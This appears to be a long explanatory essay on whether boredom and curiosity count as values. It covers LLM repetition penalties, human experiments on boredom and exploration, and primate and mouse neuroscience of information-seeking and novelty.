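Suppose Masha would get 8 points of enjoyment from a meat curry, 6 from a meat pie, 7 from a cheese curry and 1 from a cheese pie. She chooses a restaurant first and then eats whichever of its two dishes is on that day. If she asks "meat or dairy?", meat averages 7 and dairy 4, so she goes to the meat restaurant. If she asks "curry or pie?", curry averages 7.5 and pie 3.5, so she goes to the curry house. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but the first question leads her to eat meat pie half the time and never cheese curry, which she likes more than meat pie.

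In an artificial agent, the state space may simply reflect the rewards. Aronowitz imagines a designer who wants a robot to get out of hedge mazes quickly. The designer could score each candidate state space like this:

value of a state space = expected result of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

A robot built to escape a hedge maze needs little more than a floor plan, while one built to trim the hedges has to represent their height. An observer could guess each robot's job from its state space, but the designer had already fixed the robot's goals, and the state space adds nothing to them.

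Human state spaces have other sources, such as language. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which Gerwien and von Stutterheim asked people to press a key whenever a new event began in a video. When someone changed direction, which French tends to express with a new verb, French speakers tended to mark a new event and German speakers did not. Old values could persist in a similar way, because updating every stored distinction after a change of mind would take a lot of work. Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested this directly. She concludes that Masha is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict either by changing how she plans or by caring about the old distinction again.

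The division itself is hard to treat as a value because it shows what Masha pays attention to, but not which outcomes she prefers. Someone who wanted to break the dietary rules at every meal would also need to keep track of meat and dairy. Aronowitz can reply that caring about something partly means attending to it, but attention alone doesn't make one outcome better than another.

Masha's case also differs from boredom in that her state space is itself a representation, though not of value. If she were a neural network, researchers could look for features for meat and dairy and see whether they were active when she planned lunch. A tendency to tire of things doesn't require any particular set of categories, but it does require some way to decide what counts as a repeat, and a state space matters for that. OpenAI's frequency penalty counts tokens, so it doesn't treat "big" followed by "large"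 as repetition, though a person might.

### Value or mere cause?

A sceptic could accept all these examples and still deny that any unrepresented tendency is a value. A car may reliably pull to the left, but we wouldn't say it values going left. A tendency is more plausibly a value if it is stable across situations and resists removal, and if the system pursues the same result by varied means and endorses the tendency on reflection.

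Stability is the easiest test to pass. The car passes it, and so does the repetition penalty, which works on any text and with any model. The penalty is too stable, because it counts a necessary "the" the same way as a pointless "very". Human boredom is less regular, since it can arise in almost any activity, yet Hanson's contented winners seem to escape it for years.

Whether a system can vary its means is more revealing. Cummins contrasts an expert who repairs an appliance by following the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug" with a novice who believes that unplugged appliances don't start and has to work out what to do. The novice is slower, but if the plug were out of reach, the same belief might lead the novice to try a lamp in the socket. The penalty is like the expert's rule without any underlying belief. If a word led by 10 points and the penalty were 0.5 per repetition, the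 sampler would need 20 repetitions to close the gap, and would try nothing else in the meantime. A bored person in a lecture, by contrast, might doodle, daydream, start an argument or leave.

This flexibility depends on representations, because nobody can plan to leave a room without representing the door. But the system doesn't have to represent novelty. A control signal that rose whenever learning slowed could trigger the planner to search for something else to do, and the planner would work out the different ways of doing it. So an unrepresented drive can pass this test if it is connected to something that can plan.

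Resistance to removal can mean that a value outlasts whatever first produced it. Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which survive the loss of the original reward, from instrumental ones, which fade. A programmer can remove the penalty at once by setting it to zero, but a habit that training has left in the weights is harder to remove. Boredom is also hard to remove, since deciding that a dull job is important doesn't make it interesting. This isn't enough to make boredom a value, because a stammer is hard to remove too and nobody would call that a value. A system acting to protect the tendency would be stronger evidence, but bored people rarely do this, and most would switch off their boredom in a waiting room if they could.

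Endorsement is meant to exclude compulsions. Sotala borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. Another example, from the discussion of the online essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, is a sadist who enjoys hurting people but disapproves of it and refrains. The essay treats rewards as evidence of a person's values. If the sadist knows that the pleasure is hardwired, it is weaker evidence of a value, because the hardwiring already explains it. Some readers thought that the pleasure and the disapproval were two different kinds of value. The reward theory of desire doesn't help settle whether they are, since a reward system alone can't distinguish a desire that someone identifies with from one they would disown.

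The penalty can't pass this test. Its programmers may endorse it, but the sampler can't reflect on anything. If a user asked about repetition, the language model might well give a disapproving answer, but that answer would depend on the network's own concept of repetition. The model could give the same answer with the penalty switched off.

People dislike boredom, but many would refuse to become someone who could replay one superb experience forever without getting bored, as in Yudkowsky's example. They need a concept of repetition to refuse, so a drive can pass this test only once the person who has it has come to represent it. They may have learned about the drive by noticing how they behave, long after it began to shape their lives.

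The sceptic is therefore right about the repetition penalty, which passes only the test that a faulty car would pass. Boredom does much better, and it could pass the tests short of endorsement without any concept of novelty. It is harder to decide whether endorsement should be required, because an addiction can count as a value if it isn't, but a baby who is tired of a toy doesn't value a change if it is.

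## What do experiments on human boredom and curiosity show?

Experiments can partly test whether many kinds of activity bore people, and whether boredom makes them look for something else by whatever means they have. Psychologists have bored people with games, sums, pictures and empty rooms, and recorded what they did in response.

### Too easy and too hard

*Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point* (Trudel, Risko and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which people were most bored when a task was either very easy or very hard. In *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom*, Struk and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a computer, after falsely telling them that it followed a strategy they could exploit. Some players won every round, so they could assume they had quickly worked out the strategy, while others lost every round.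 Players who felt either most or least in control reported the most boredom. In a task that Westgate and Wilson designed to resemble air traffic control, boredom was highest at the easiest and hardest levels.

Trudel and colleagues propose that people regulate their mental engagement much as the body regulates its temperature. In their account, each person has a preferred range of engagement, and boredom, effort and anxiety are among the signals that the person has left it. The range can shift with experience. Someone who comes to expect more engagement will find fewer things engaging, which might explain why some people are bored so often.

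This theory has no new data behind it, and the paper acknowledges that the two experiments measured engagement only indirectly. Because the preferred range depends on context, goals and past experience, the theory could be made to fit almost any result after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure a person's range first and then predict when that person will get bored.

Trudel and colleagues also note that a bored person wants to be engaged but doesn't want anything on offer, and may be unable to say what would help. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, contrast this with anger, using the example of a driver stuck in traffic on the way to a meeting. At first the driver is angry because the traffic is blocking a specific goal, arriving on time. As the anger gives way to boredom, the driver wants only a change from the current state, and may look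 with interest at a gruesome accident. Bench and Lench thought boredom could push people towards unpleasant experiences as easily as pleasant ones. This was largely a prediction, because a literature search at the time had found only 12 articles reporting experiments on the effects of boredom.

### Preferring work to nothing

People usually avoid mental effort when they can. In *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024) tested this tendency against boredom by having students choose between two of three tasks at a time. In one task, students saw four digits in quick succession and had to add 1 to each. In a harder version, they had to add 3, so that 3, 7, 1, 9 became 6, 0, 4, 2. In the third, they sat for ten seconds in front of the words "do nothing". Each student made 60 choices, and no choice could shorten the experiment or earn anything extra.

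The students chose the harder sum, adding 3, more often when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was the easier sum. The odds of choosing it were roughly twice as high for students working online and about 30 per cent higher in the laboratory. If the students had cared only about avoiding effort, they should have chosen the harder sum least often when they could do nothing instead.

The surroundings mattered more. The 51 students in the laboratory analysis sat alone in a room without their phones, and their odds of choosing the more demanding option were 2.55 times those of the 49 students online. At that ratio, someone who would choose it half the time online would choose it about 72 per cent of the time in the laboratory. People who are supposed to be doing nothing at home can do something else instead. Thirteen of the original 70 online participants admitted that they had, compared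 with one of 56 in the laboratory, and the researchers excluded these people from the analysis. They ran the two experiments in different months instead of assigning students to them at random, so some of the difference could have another cause.

### Two buttons and a stream of pictures

Embrey and colleagues varied how demanding an activity was, whereas Seiler, Dan and colleagues varied only its monotony in *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* (2022). Participants repeatedly clicked one of two buttons, and each click showed a picture of an everyday object. One button always showed the same picture, while the other drew from a library of 449. Neither button gave a reward. Within a few dozen clicks, participants were choosing the varied button about 80 per cent of the time. They avoided monotony to a similar degree when the buttons played spoken words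 instead.

The first three experiments had 49, 53 and 40 participants. In the second, participants who avoided monotony more also tended to report more boredom. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, and confirmed a prediction from the first experiment, where it was 0.30.

A fourth experiment, with 148 participants, tested what counts as monotony. The obvious measure is the relative size of the two libraries, but it failed. People favoured a library of eight pictures over a single picture much more strongly than they favoured 64 pictures over eight, although the ratio is the same. A better measure was the entropy of the pictures that each person had actually seen from a button:

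entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each picture's share of the pictures seen so far, and Σ sums over all the pictures. Suppose someone has clicked each button eight times. A button that has shown one picture eight times has an entropy of 0 bits. One with a library of eight might have shown two pictures twice and four pictures once, which gives 2.5 bits. One with a library of 64 might have shown eight different pictures, which gives 3 bits. The entropy gap between the one-picture button and the library of eight is 2.5 bits, but the gap between the libraries of eight and 64 is only 0.5 bits, because most of the larger library is still unseen.

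Seiler and colleagues used this entropy difference, together with each person's habit of favouring one button, to predict individual choices. They predicted up to 77 per cent of choices correctly when the libraries differed greatly, and about 60 per cent when the libraries were the same size. The entropy difference alone predicted choices better than the button habit alone.

The participants learned nothing useful from the pictures, so this preference looks like the drive for entropy that would keep someone playing a game whose background changes at random. Average boredom across the 201 participants still rose from 35 to 91 on a 100-point scale, whichever buttons they had chosen. Entropy evidently affects which of two dull options people prefer, but isn't enough to make either one interesting.

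### The value of looking elsewhere

*The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) describes three experiments by Geana and colleagues in which participants predicted a series of numbers between 0 and 100. In one version, the numbers clustered around an average that participants could learn. In another, they were completely random. In a third, participants saw each number before "predicting" it. Participants were more bored when their prediction errors were changing less, a sign that they were learning little.

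When participants could switch freely between versions, they spent most of their time on the clustered numbers, although they would have earned more from the version that gave the answers away. Random numbers have more entropy than clustered ones, so a drive for entropy alone would have led people to the random version. But clustered numbers are easier to guess, so the prospect of reward could partly explain why people preferred them to random ones. Their choice to give up guaranteed rewards is better evidence that people value learning.

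In the last experiment, participants chose between two uncertain options while knowing what task would come next. Those expecting a more interesting task found the current one more boring, even though they couldn't switch to it early. People who were more bored also explored more.

Agrawal and colleagues explain such results with a model in which boredom tracks the value of the information to be had from doing something else. They start with Q, the reward that an agent expects from taking an action a in a situation s, and add the value of information, or VOI:

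Q_VOI(s, a) = Q(s, a) + VOI(s, a)

VOI(s, a) ≈ Gain × Need

Gain is how much the agent expects its choices to improve after it learns the result of the action. Need is how often it expects to use that knowledge, with later occasions counting for less. An agent is bored when its current task has a lower total than some alternative.

As a simple case, they imagine a familiar task that always gives a reward of 1 and a second task last known to give 0. After every round, the second task's reward goes up or down by 1 with equal probability. Its average reward is still 0, so an agent that considered only Q would never try it.

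After two changes, the payoff has one chance in four of being 2, two chances of being 0 and one of being −2. If the agent looks and finds 2, it can switch and earn 1 more per round than before. Otherwise it goes back to the familiar task. The gain is therefore 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for each future choice. Suppose, for simplicity, that Need is 2:

| Changes since the agent last looked | Gain | Q + VOI of the other task | Q + VOI of the familiar task |
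|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 1.19 | 1 |

By the sixth change, trying the other task is worth more than staying. The agent has become less certain about the other task, so checking it is more valuable, even though the familiar task is the same as before. If Need were 4, the two tasks would already tie after two changes. This fits a finding by Robert Wilson and colleagues that people explore more when they have more choices left to make.

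The model helps explain why boredom keeps coming back. Unlike the fixed levers in Yudkowsky's argument, the options in this model drift, so uncertainty about them builds up again after each look. The same equation accounts for boredom with tasks at both extremes of difficulty, because people have nothing more to learn from a task they have mastered or one that is too random to predict.

Agrawal and colleagues treat fatigue as the counterpart of boredom. In their model, fatigue tracks the value of processing information offline, which means working through what one already knows instead of collecting more. Their main example is replay, in which the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, runs through sequences of places while an animal rests. The model predicts that a difficult task will be tiring while there is still much to work out and less tiring as it becomes automatic, while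 an easy, repetitive task will be boring.

The evidence for separating boredom from fatigue is mixed. Blain and colleagues had people work on memory tasks for several hours and found that those with the harder tasks became more impulsive in choices about money. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since boredom should have affected the easier group more. But Milyavskaya and colleagues found that a task designed to be boring increased reported fatigue more than one designed to take effort. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may have confused people, or that bored participants tired themselves by letting their minds wander.

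According to Agrawal and colleagues, the brain must compute these quantities in order to decide what to do. It can't be computing them exactly, because the calculation is intractable in most tasks. They mention a cheaper substitute from computer science:

VOI = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the number of choices made so far, and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen option i. After 100 choices, an option tried four times gets a bonus of 1.52 and one tried 96 times gets 0.31. A system could compute the bonus using only a tally for each option.

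### A push and a pull

Curiosity also leads people to seek information, but it usually has a specific target, such as the answer to a question. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare curiosity to appetite and boredom to hunger, because boredom pushes a person away from a situation that offers too little information without favouring any particular alternative. Boredom is also unpleasant and attention drifts, whereas curiosity is pleasant and attention is focused.

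Boredom and curiosity can be hard to tell apart by watching someone's behavior. Seiler and Dan give the example of a patient leafing through a magazine in a waiting room, who could be escaping boredom or following up an intriguing headline.

In the best-known experiment on people with nothing to do, published in 2014, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left 55 students alone for 15 minutes, asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts, and gave them a button that delivered an electric shock. The students had already felt the shock, and 76 per cent had said they would pay to avoid it. Even so, 25 of the 55 shocked themselves at least once, and one did so 190 times.

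Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people find being left alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they prefer a shock. Fox and colleagues point out in their commentary, *Is thinking really aversive?*, that 57 per cent never pressed the shock button and only 17 per cent took more than two shocks. These percentages appear to cover the 42 students who would have paid to avoid the shock. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent almost the whole period thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by their data.

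If people mainly wanted relief from an unpleasant situation, they should choose the mildest shock available. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested this in four experiments with 254 people, reported in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*. In the first, 70 participants had separate buttons for a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Sixty-two of them shocked themselves, and most tried all four buttons. The median participant took ten shocks. In another experiment, helping people to think pleasant thoughts didn't stop them from shocking themselves.

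Eder and colleagues think that many participants were curious about the shocks and how they would react to them. In the original study, too, most of those who shocked themselves expressed such curiosity when asked why, and they didn't rate the period as significantly more boring than the other participants did. But boredom may also have played a part, perhaps at different moments from curiosity. In the first of the new experiments, people who were more bored tended to take more shocks (a correlation of 0.31), as did people who found the period more exciting (0.30).

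Seiler and colleagues tried to separate boredom from curiosity in their button task. They asked people to rate how pleasant and how arousing the task was, and to give the same ratings for how they would feel if they were bored or curious. The ratings for the task were much closer to those for imagined boredom, which was unpleasant and not very arousing, than to those for imagined curiosity. This supports their interpretation that boredom drove the clicks, but the evidence is self-reported, and the clicks alone would have looked the same if curiosity had driven them.

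### Following one's own progress

Some theories propose that curious people choose what to investigate by following their learning progress, meaning how quickly they are improving. This would steer them away from subjects that nobody can learn and from easy ones that would teach them nothing new. Someone whose accuracy has risen from 50 to 70 per cent has made 20 points of progress. Someone stuck at 50 per cent on a random task has made none, nor has someone who always gets an easy task right.

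Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, let 382 people choose among four families of cartoon monsters over 250 rounds. In each round, participants guessed which of two foods a monster liked and saw whether they were right. In three families, the monsters' features determined their tastes by rules of increasing complexity, while in the fourth the tastes were random. The researchers told 186 people to choose however they liked and the other 196 to learn as much as possible for a test.

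| Family of monsters | Share of rounds, free choice | Share of rounds, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 33% | 21% |
| Same rule, with a distracting feature | 21% | 19% |
| Rule combining two features | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

Neither group followed learning progress in any obvious way. The people choosing freely slightly favoured the easiest family, and those told to learn spent the most time on the one they couldn't learn. A drive for difficulty would explain the second result better than a drive for learning progress. The evidence for learning progress comes from models of individual choices. The models that fitted best used both a person's recent accuracy, which explained why people avoided easy tasks, and the change in that accuracy.

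People also differed widely. Nearly a third of those choosing freely mastered all three rules, and they spent more time on the two hardest families, much like the people told to learn. Across both groups, those who learned the most tended to choose tasks of intermediate difficulty.

Other experiments support a role for learning progress. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people explore environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People tended to stay in an environment while they were learning from it. When they moved on, they favoured environments that looked new and where they expected to make progress. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that both factors also guided the choices of 102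 four-year-olds in a touchscreen game with hidden characters. Children that young are unlikely to have learned from their culture that a varied life is a good one, so this counts against explaining all novelty-seeking as an ideal picked up through language.

Researchers still disagree about what people are tracking. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (2024) that the size of a change in performance should matter whether performance is improving or getting worse. On this measure, a skilled player whose accuracy suddenly fell because the rules had changed would become more interested in the game, whereas on a simple measure of improvement the player would find it less attractive. They say new experiments are needed to distinguish between the competing definitions.

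### Children, adults and AI agents in one game

Most of these experiments offer people only a few options. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead used Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and try to stay alive. The 2025 preprint by Lidayan and colleagues analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older, who played for up to 20 minutes with no instructions about goals and no visible score. It compared them with AI agents trained for a million steps each. Some agents were rewarded for variety or for unfamiliar situations, and others for making progress in the game. The baseline was an untrained agent that acted at random.

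The researchers calculated three quantities from the record of each player's actions. Entropy measured how varied the player's situations were, using the same formula as in the picture task. Information gain measured how much was new in what the player tried. For each combination of a situation and an action, the accumulated information was:

information = ln(1 + number of times tried)

The first attempt therefore adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth only 0.10.

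Empowerment measured how much control the player had over what happened next, defined as the most information the player's choice of action could carry about the next situation. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits. If all four do nothing, or if their results are completely random, it is zero.

In the preprint, people with higher entropy and empowerment got further in the game, but information gain was not reliably linked to progress. In the 2026 version, all three were linked to progress in both children and adults, although in children the link was weaker for information gain than for the other two. The link may be weaker partly because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions achieve nothing.

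For both people and AI agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that explorers look for novelty at first and control later. If so, a drive for novelty would be only part of human curiosity, and its importance would change as a person learned.

The correlations don't show that anyone was pursuing these quantities. The researchers defined a situation partly by what the player was carrying, so making a new tool created a new situation. Progress in the game would therefore tend to increase entropy even for a player who cared only about tools. Previous experience may also have helped, since 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had played Minecraft.

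Adults outperformed the agents rewarded for exploring, which needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar levels. One type of agent was rewarded for varied situations but ended up with less entropy than the other trained agents, so an observer who saw only the results might not have guessed what its training rewarded.

Some children may also have used language to guide their exploration. Among the ten who talked to themselves enough for the researchers to analyse, those who more often mentioned goals, such as getting some stone, achieved more (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is very small, and Lidayan and colleagues call the finding preliminary. But it illustrates that people can pursue explicit goals while they explore, whatever started them exploring.

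### What behaviour can settle

The experiments support the idea that boredom regulates behaviour without having a fixed object. People get bored with winning and losing, with pictures and spoken words, and with having nothing to do. They then turn to whatever else is available, which can include mental arithmetic. It is less certain that a single process causes boredom. Seiler and Dan list monotony, poor attention, lack of control and lack of meaning among its causes, and several mechanisms could produce feelings that people call boredom.

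Behaviour can also rule out some simple mechanisms. A sampler's repetition penalty depends only on what has already happened. If boredom worked that way, expecting an interesting task later couldn't make the current one more boring, but it did in an experiment by Geana and colleagues. This suggests that boredom depends on some estimate of what else there is to do. Embrey and colleagues found less support for this. In the laboratory, people rated the easier sum as less boring when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was the harder sum, but online the alternative didn't affect the ratings.

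None of this shows that the brain doesn't represent the process. The leading models all involve a quantity researchers could look for in the brain, such as the value of information or the rate of learning. This quantity would be a control signal rather than a concept of novelty, although the brain would still need to represent the options it was comparing.

A good fit also doesn't show that the brain computes the quantity in the model. Nothing inside the agent that acted at random in Crafter computed its entropy, but anyone with a record of its moves can calculate it. Agrawal and colleagues mainly describe what an ideal agent should do, and leave open how the brain approximates it. Two people could make the same choices even if one kept a running estimate of learning progress and the other had many separate habits that usually led away from unproductive tasks. If an experimenter could find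 that estimate and hold it steady, the first person should no longer get bored when learning slowed, but the second person would behave as before because they have no such estimate.

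## Can curiosity and boredom be read from brain activity?

People and other animals get curious, so if researchers fail to find curiosity in a brain, they must be using the wrong methods or looking in the wrong place. That makes the brain a useful test case for AI systems, where the drive may not exist. Besides watching behaviour, neuroscientists can record single neurons, silence them with a drug, and check whether an animal still seeks what it sought before.

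### Wanting to know

Information is usually useful, so curiosity is hard to distinguish from an indirect appetite for food or water. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) tested whether monkeys would seek information that could not get them more water. Two monkeys chose between two coloured targets by looking at one. One colour led to a symbol that revealed whether the coming drink of water would be large or small, and the other led to a meaningless symbol. The drink came a few seconds after the choice, and both sizes were equally likely whichever colour the monkey had chosen. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other chose it almost always.

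The monkeys may have used the warning to prepare their mouths for the water, and so enjoyed it more. To test this, the researchers gave the information well before the drink on every trial and let the monkeys choose whether to get the information immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys preferred to get it immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choice of colour.

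The researchers also recorded 47 neurons that they presumed to release dopamine. Such neurons fire in a burst when a reward is better than expected and go quiet when it is worse. These neurons responded to water in this way, but they also fired more for the colour that signalled information was coming than for the other colour, although both were followed by the same amount of water on average. One monkey's preference varied from day to day, and the neurons tended to distinguish the colours more sharply when the preference was stronger (a correlation of 0.44).

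This fits Byrnes's idea that curiosity has its own reward signal, but there are other explanations. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that a symbol for good news may please a monkey more than a symbol for bad news disappoints it. *The value of what's to come* proposes a similar model, in which the surprise of early news about a reward increases the pleasure of looking forward to it. On either account, the monkeys would be seeking pleasant anticipation more than knowledge.

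White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network for information seeking*, followed such signals over time. A picture showed a monkey how likely it was to get juice three seconds later. On some trials, a second picture revealed the outcome after one second. On others, the second picture was uninformative, and the monkey learned the outcome only when the juice was due. The researchers recorded 154 neurons that responded to uncertain rewards, in the anterior cingulate cortex and two parts of the basal ganglia. In 65 of them, activity rose or fell in anticipation of the informative picture. Many of the same neurons also anticipated the juice when the monkey did not yet know whether it would come. They responded much less when the monkey already knew that juice was coming, so their activity reflected anticipation of information rather than of the juice itself.

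The activity also changed before the monkeys moved their eyes towards the picture, which is consistent with it helping to cause the movement. To test whether it does, White and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one of two areas of the basal ganglia on one side of the brain. Monkeys normally look sooner at a picture that will bring information. Over 17 sessions, the drug weakened this bias for pictures on the opposite side of the monkey's view, but not for those on the same side. Silencing one area slowed glances at informative pictures, while silencing the other sped up glances at uninformative ones, a pattern that a general loss of motivation would not produce.

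A mouse study by Jennifer Bussell and colleagues, published in July 2026, suggests that the value of information has its own pattern of brain activity. Thirsty mice could poke their noses into either of two ports. Both offered the same chance of water, but only one gave off odours that revealed whether water was coming. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) reports that the mice chose the informative port 78 per cent of the time. They still preferred it when it gave slightly less water, up to a shortfall of 4 to 6 microlitres. About 20 per cent of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, behaved differently when the mice expected information, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*. By also varying the amount of water, Bussell separated a pattern for the value of the information from one for the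 value of the water. Mice that had to wait longer for the water chose information more often, perhaps because they disliked the uncertainty. The recordings don't show whether these neurons drive the choice.

Human brain imaging has found related signals, though for information that people could use. In *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, D'Ambrogio, Grohn and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to model how people gathered evidence before choosing, then extracted a readable formula from it. People tried to learn roughly the same amount about each option, instead of reducing their uncertainty about one option at a time. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula tracked the value of information. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex, also comes up in research on boredom.

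### Wanting something new

A monkey that wants to know the size of its next drink may have no interest in novelty. Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022) studied novelty separately in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*. They showed monkeys familiar patterns at one side of a screen. Some patterns turned into something the monkey had never seen when it looked at them, and others turned into another familiar pattern. The monkey got the same amount of juice at the same time wherever it looked. All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to something new.

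The monkeys already knew those patterns well, so a neuron that responded to them was responding to the prospect of novelty. The researchers found such neurons in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain. Novelty changed the activity of 24 of the 103 neurons they recorded there, increasing it in 22. Only two of 32 presumed dopamine neurons responded differently in novel and familiar trials, although half responded differently to unexpected juice and to a sign that no juice was coming.

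Ogasawara and colleagues silenced the zona incerta on one side of the brain in 11 sessions with two monkeys, and the preference for novelty shrank on the opposite side of the screen. To find the source of the signal, they then recorded thousands of neurons in 17 brain regions. The richest source was a part of the temporal cortex involved in recognising objects, where novelty signals appeared earlier than in the zona incerta. Neurons in the basal forebrain responded quickly to novel objects but not to the patterns that predicted them, so they are unlikely to be what makes a monkey look for novelty.

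Mice seem to use a similar circuit. Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021) found that inhibitory neurons in the middle of the zona incerta are essential for a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse (*A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*). In a summary of a talk on this work, Ahmadlou says the cortex sends these neurons a signal to start exploring, and their response depends on how motivated the mouse is to investigate. The review *Seeking motivation and reward* adds that increasing or decreasing the circuit's activity changed only the more intensive kind of investigation.

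Some activity that looks like curiosity could be a by-product of movement, because animals move when they explore. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* reports that inhibitory neurons in the zona incerta of mice signal both exploratory and goal-directed movements, and that manipulating these neurons had little effect on overall performance. Movement is less of a problem for the monkey experiment, which compared the same eye movement towards two kinds of pattern, although the monkeys made it sooner when novelty was available.

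The experiments also suggest that "curiosity" covers more than one drive. Dopamine neurons responded to information about rewards but hardly at all to novelty for its own sake. The lateral habenula, which strongly inhibits dopamine neurons, shows the same split. On average, its neurons did not respond to novelty in the experiment by Ogasawara and colleagues. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, found that these neurons combine the value of information with the value of other rewards and influence a monkey's decisions. A researcher who had recorded only dopamine neurons might have concluded that monkeys have no drive for novelty.

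### Boredom in the scanner

Evidence on boredom is much weaker. It comes mostly from human brain imaging, which measures the combined activity of many neurons and can't show what would happen without those neurons. *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* (Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the most consistent finding is increased activity in the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when a person isn't concentrating on an outside task. The same network is also active when people daydream or recall their own past, which can be pleasant, so the review calls this increased activity a "recurrent but non-specific" correlate of boredom.

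The anterior insula is less consistently linked to boredom. Danckert and Merrifield scanned people while they rested, watched for rare events on a screen, or sat through a dull video. Participants were about equally bored each time, but the relationship between the insula and the default mode network differed. According to Seiler and colleagues, activity in the two rose and fell together when people were engaged, and moved in opposite directions during the dull video and the dull task. Danckert and Merrifield suggested that people were failing to control their attention in a monotonous setting. If so, the insula result may reflect a failure of attention that often accompanies boredom rather than boredom itself.

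Other studies conflict on which regions become more active during boredom. In *Neural networks underlying affective states in a multimodal virtual environment*, Mathiak, Klasen and colleagues (2013) scanned 13 men playing a shooting game. They defined boredom as a long stretch without goal-directed action combined with a drop in mood. During such stretches, activity fell in the hippocampus and the precuneus, a central part of the default mode network. Ulrich and colleagues found that both regions were more active during boredom than during absorption in a task. The two studies defined boredom differently, so they may not have measured the same state.

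Findings from electrical recordings of the scalp conflict too. According to Gurrieri and colleagues, one study found that slow theta waves along the middle of the head became more synchronised just before people reported boredom, while another found less frontal theta activity when researchers induced boredom.

Feelings are no easier to identify from the rest of the body. Trudel and colleagues report that about as many studies of heart rate and sweating find high arousal in bored people as find low arousal. They also describe a study in which researchers monitored people's hearts continuously and asked them how they felt whenever their heart activity changed. The researchers found no clear evidence that particular feelings have distinct bodily patterns.

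Boredom can still affect the body. *Cognitive homeostasis*, Trudel's University of Waterloo thesis, describes an experiment in which inducing boredom produced a stress response in the nervous system's control of the heart. But many other things are stressful, so a researcher could not infer boredom from the stress response alone.

The weak results may come from the methods, because none of these studies tested whether silencing a candidate region makes boredom disappear. *Functional Heterogeneity within the Primate Ventral Striatum for Motivational Regulation* reports that silencing one part of the ventral striatum, a region linked to motivation, made monkeys rest, while silencing another made them "check" things compulsively. In both cases, they worked for rewards as before. So some circuits seem to regulate how active an animal is without changing how much it wants a reward, but it is unknown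 whether any of them regulates boredom. Seiler and colleagues suggest using their two-button task in a scanner, which would at least let researchers vary monotony while keeping the reward at zero.

### A signal that sets the rate of learning

A brain signal may also change how an animal learns without pushing it towards any particular action at the time. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine does this. They trained nine thirsty mice with a half-second tone, followed a second later by sweetened water. The water came whatever the mice did, but over about 800 trials the mice learned to collect it faster by getting ready during the delay and reacting more quickly when it arrived.

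On the usual account, dopamine carries an error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Coddington and colleagues propose that dopamine instead sets how much the animal changes its behaviour in response to an error that comes from elsewhere. In simplified form:

new tendency = old tendency + rate × error

Suppose the ideal tendency to get ready at the tone is 1, two mice start at 0, and the error is the gap between a mouse's current tendency and the ideal. One mouse has a learning rate of 0.01 and the other 0.02.

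| Trials completed | Tendency at rate 0.01 | Tendency at rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mice are almost indistinguishable after one trial and the same again after 800, so an observer would have to follow them in between to see what the rate does.

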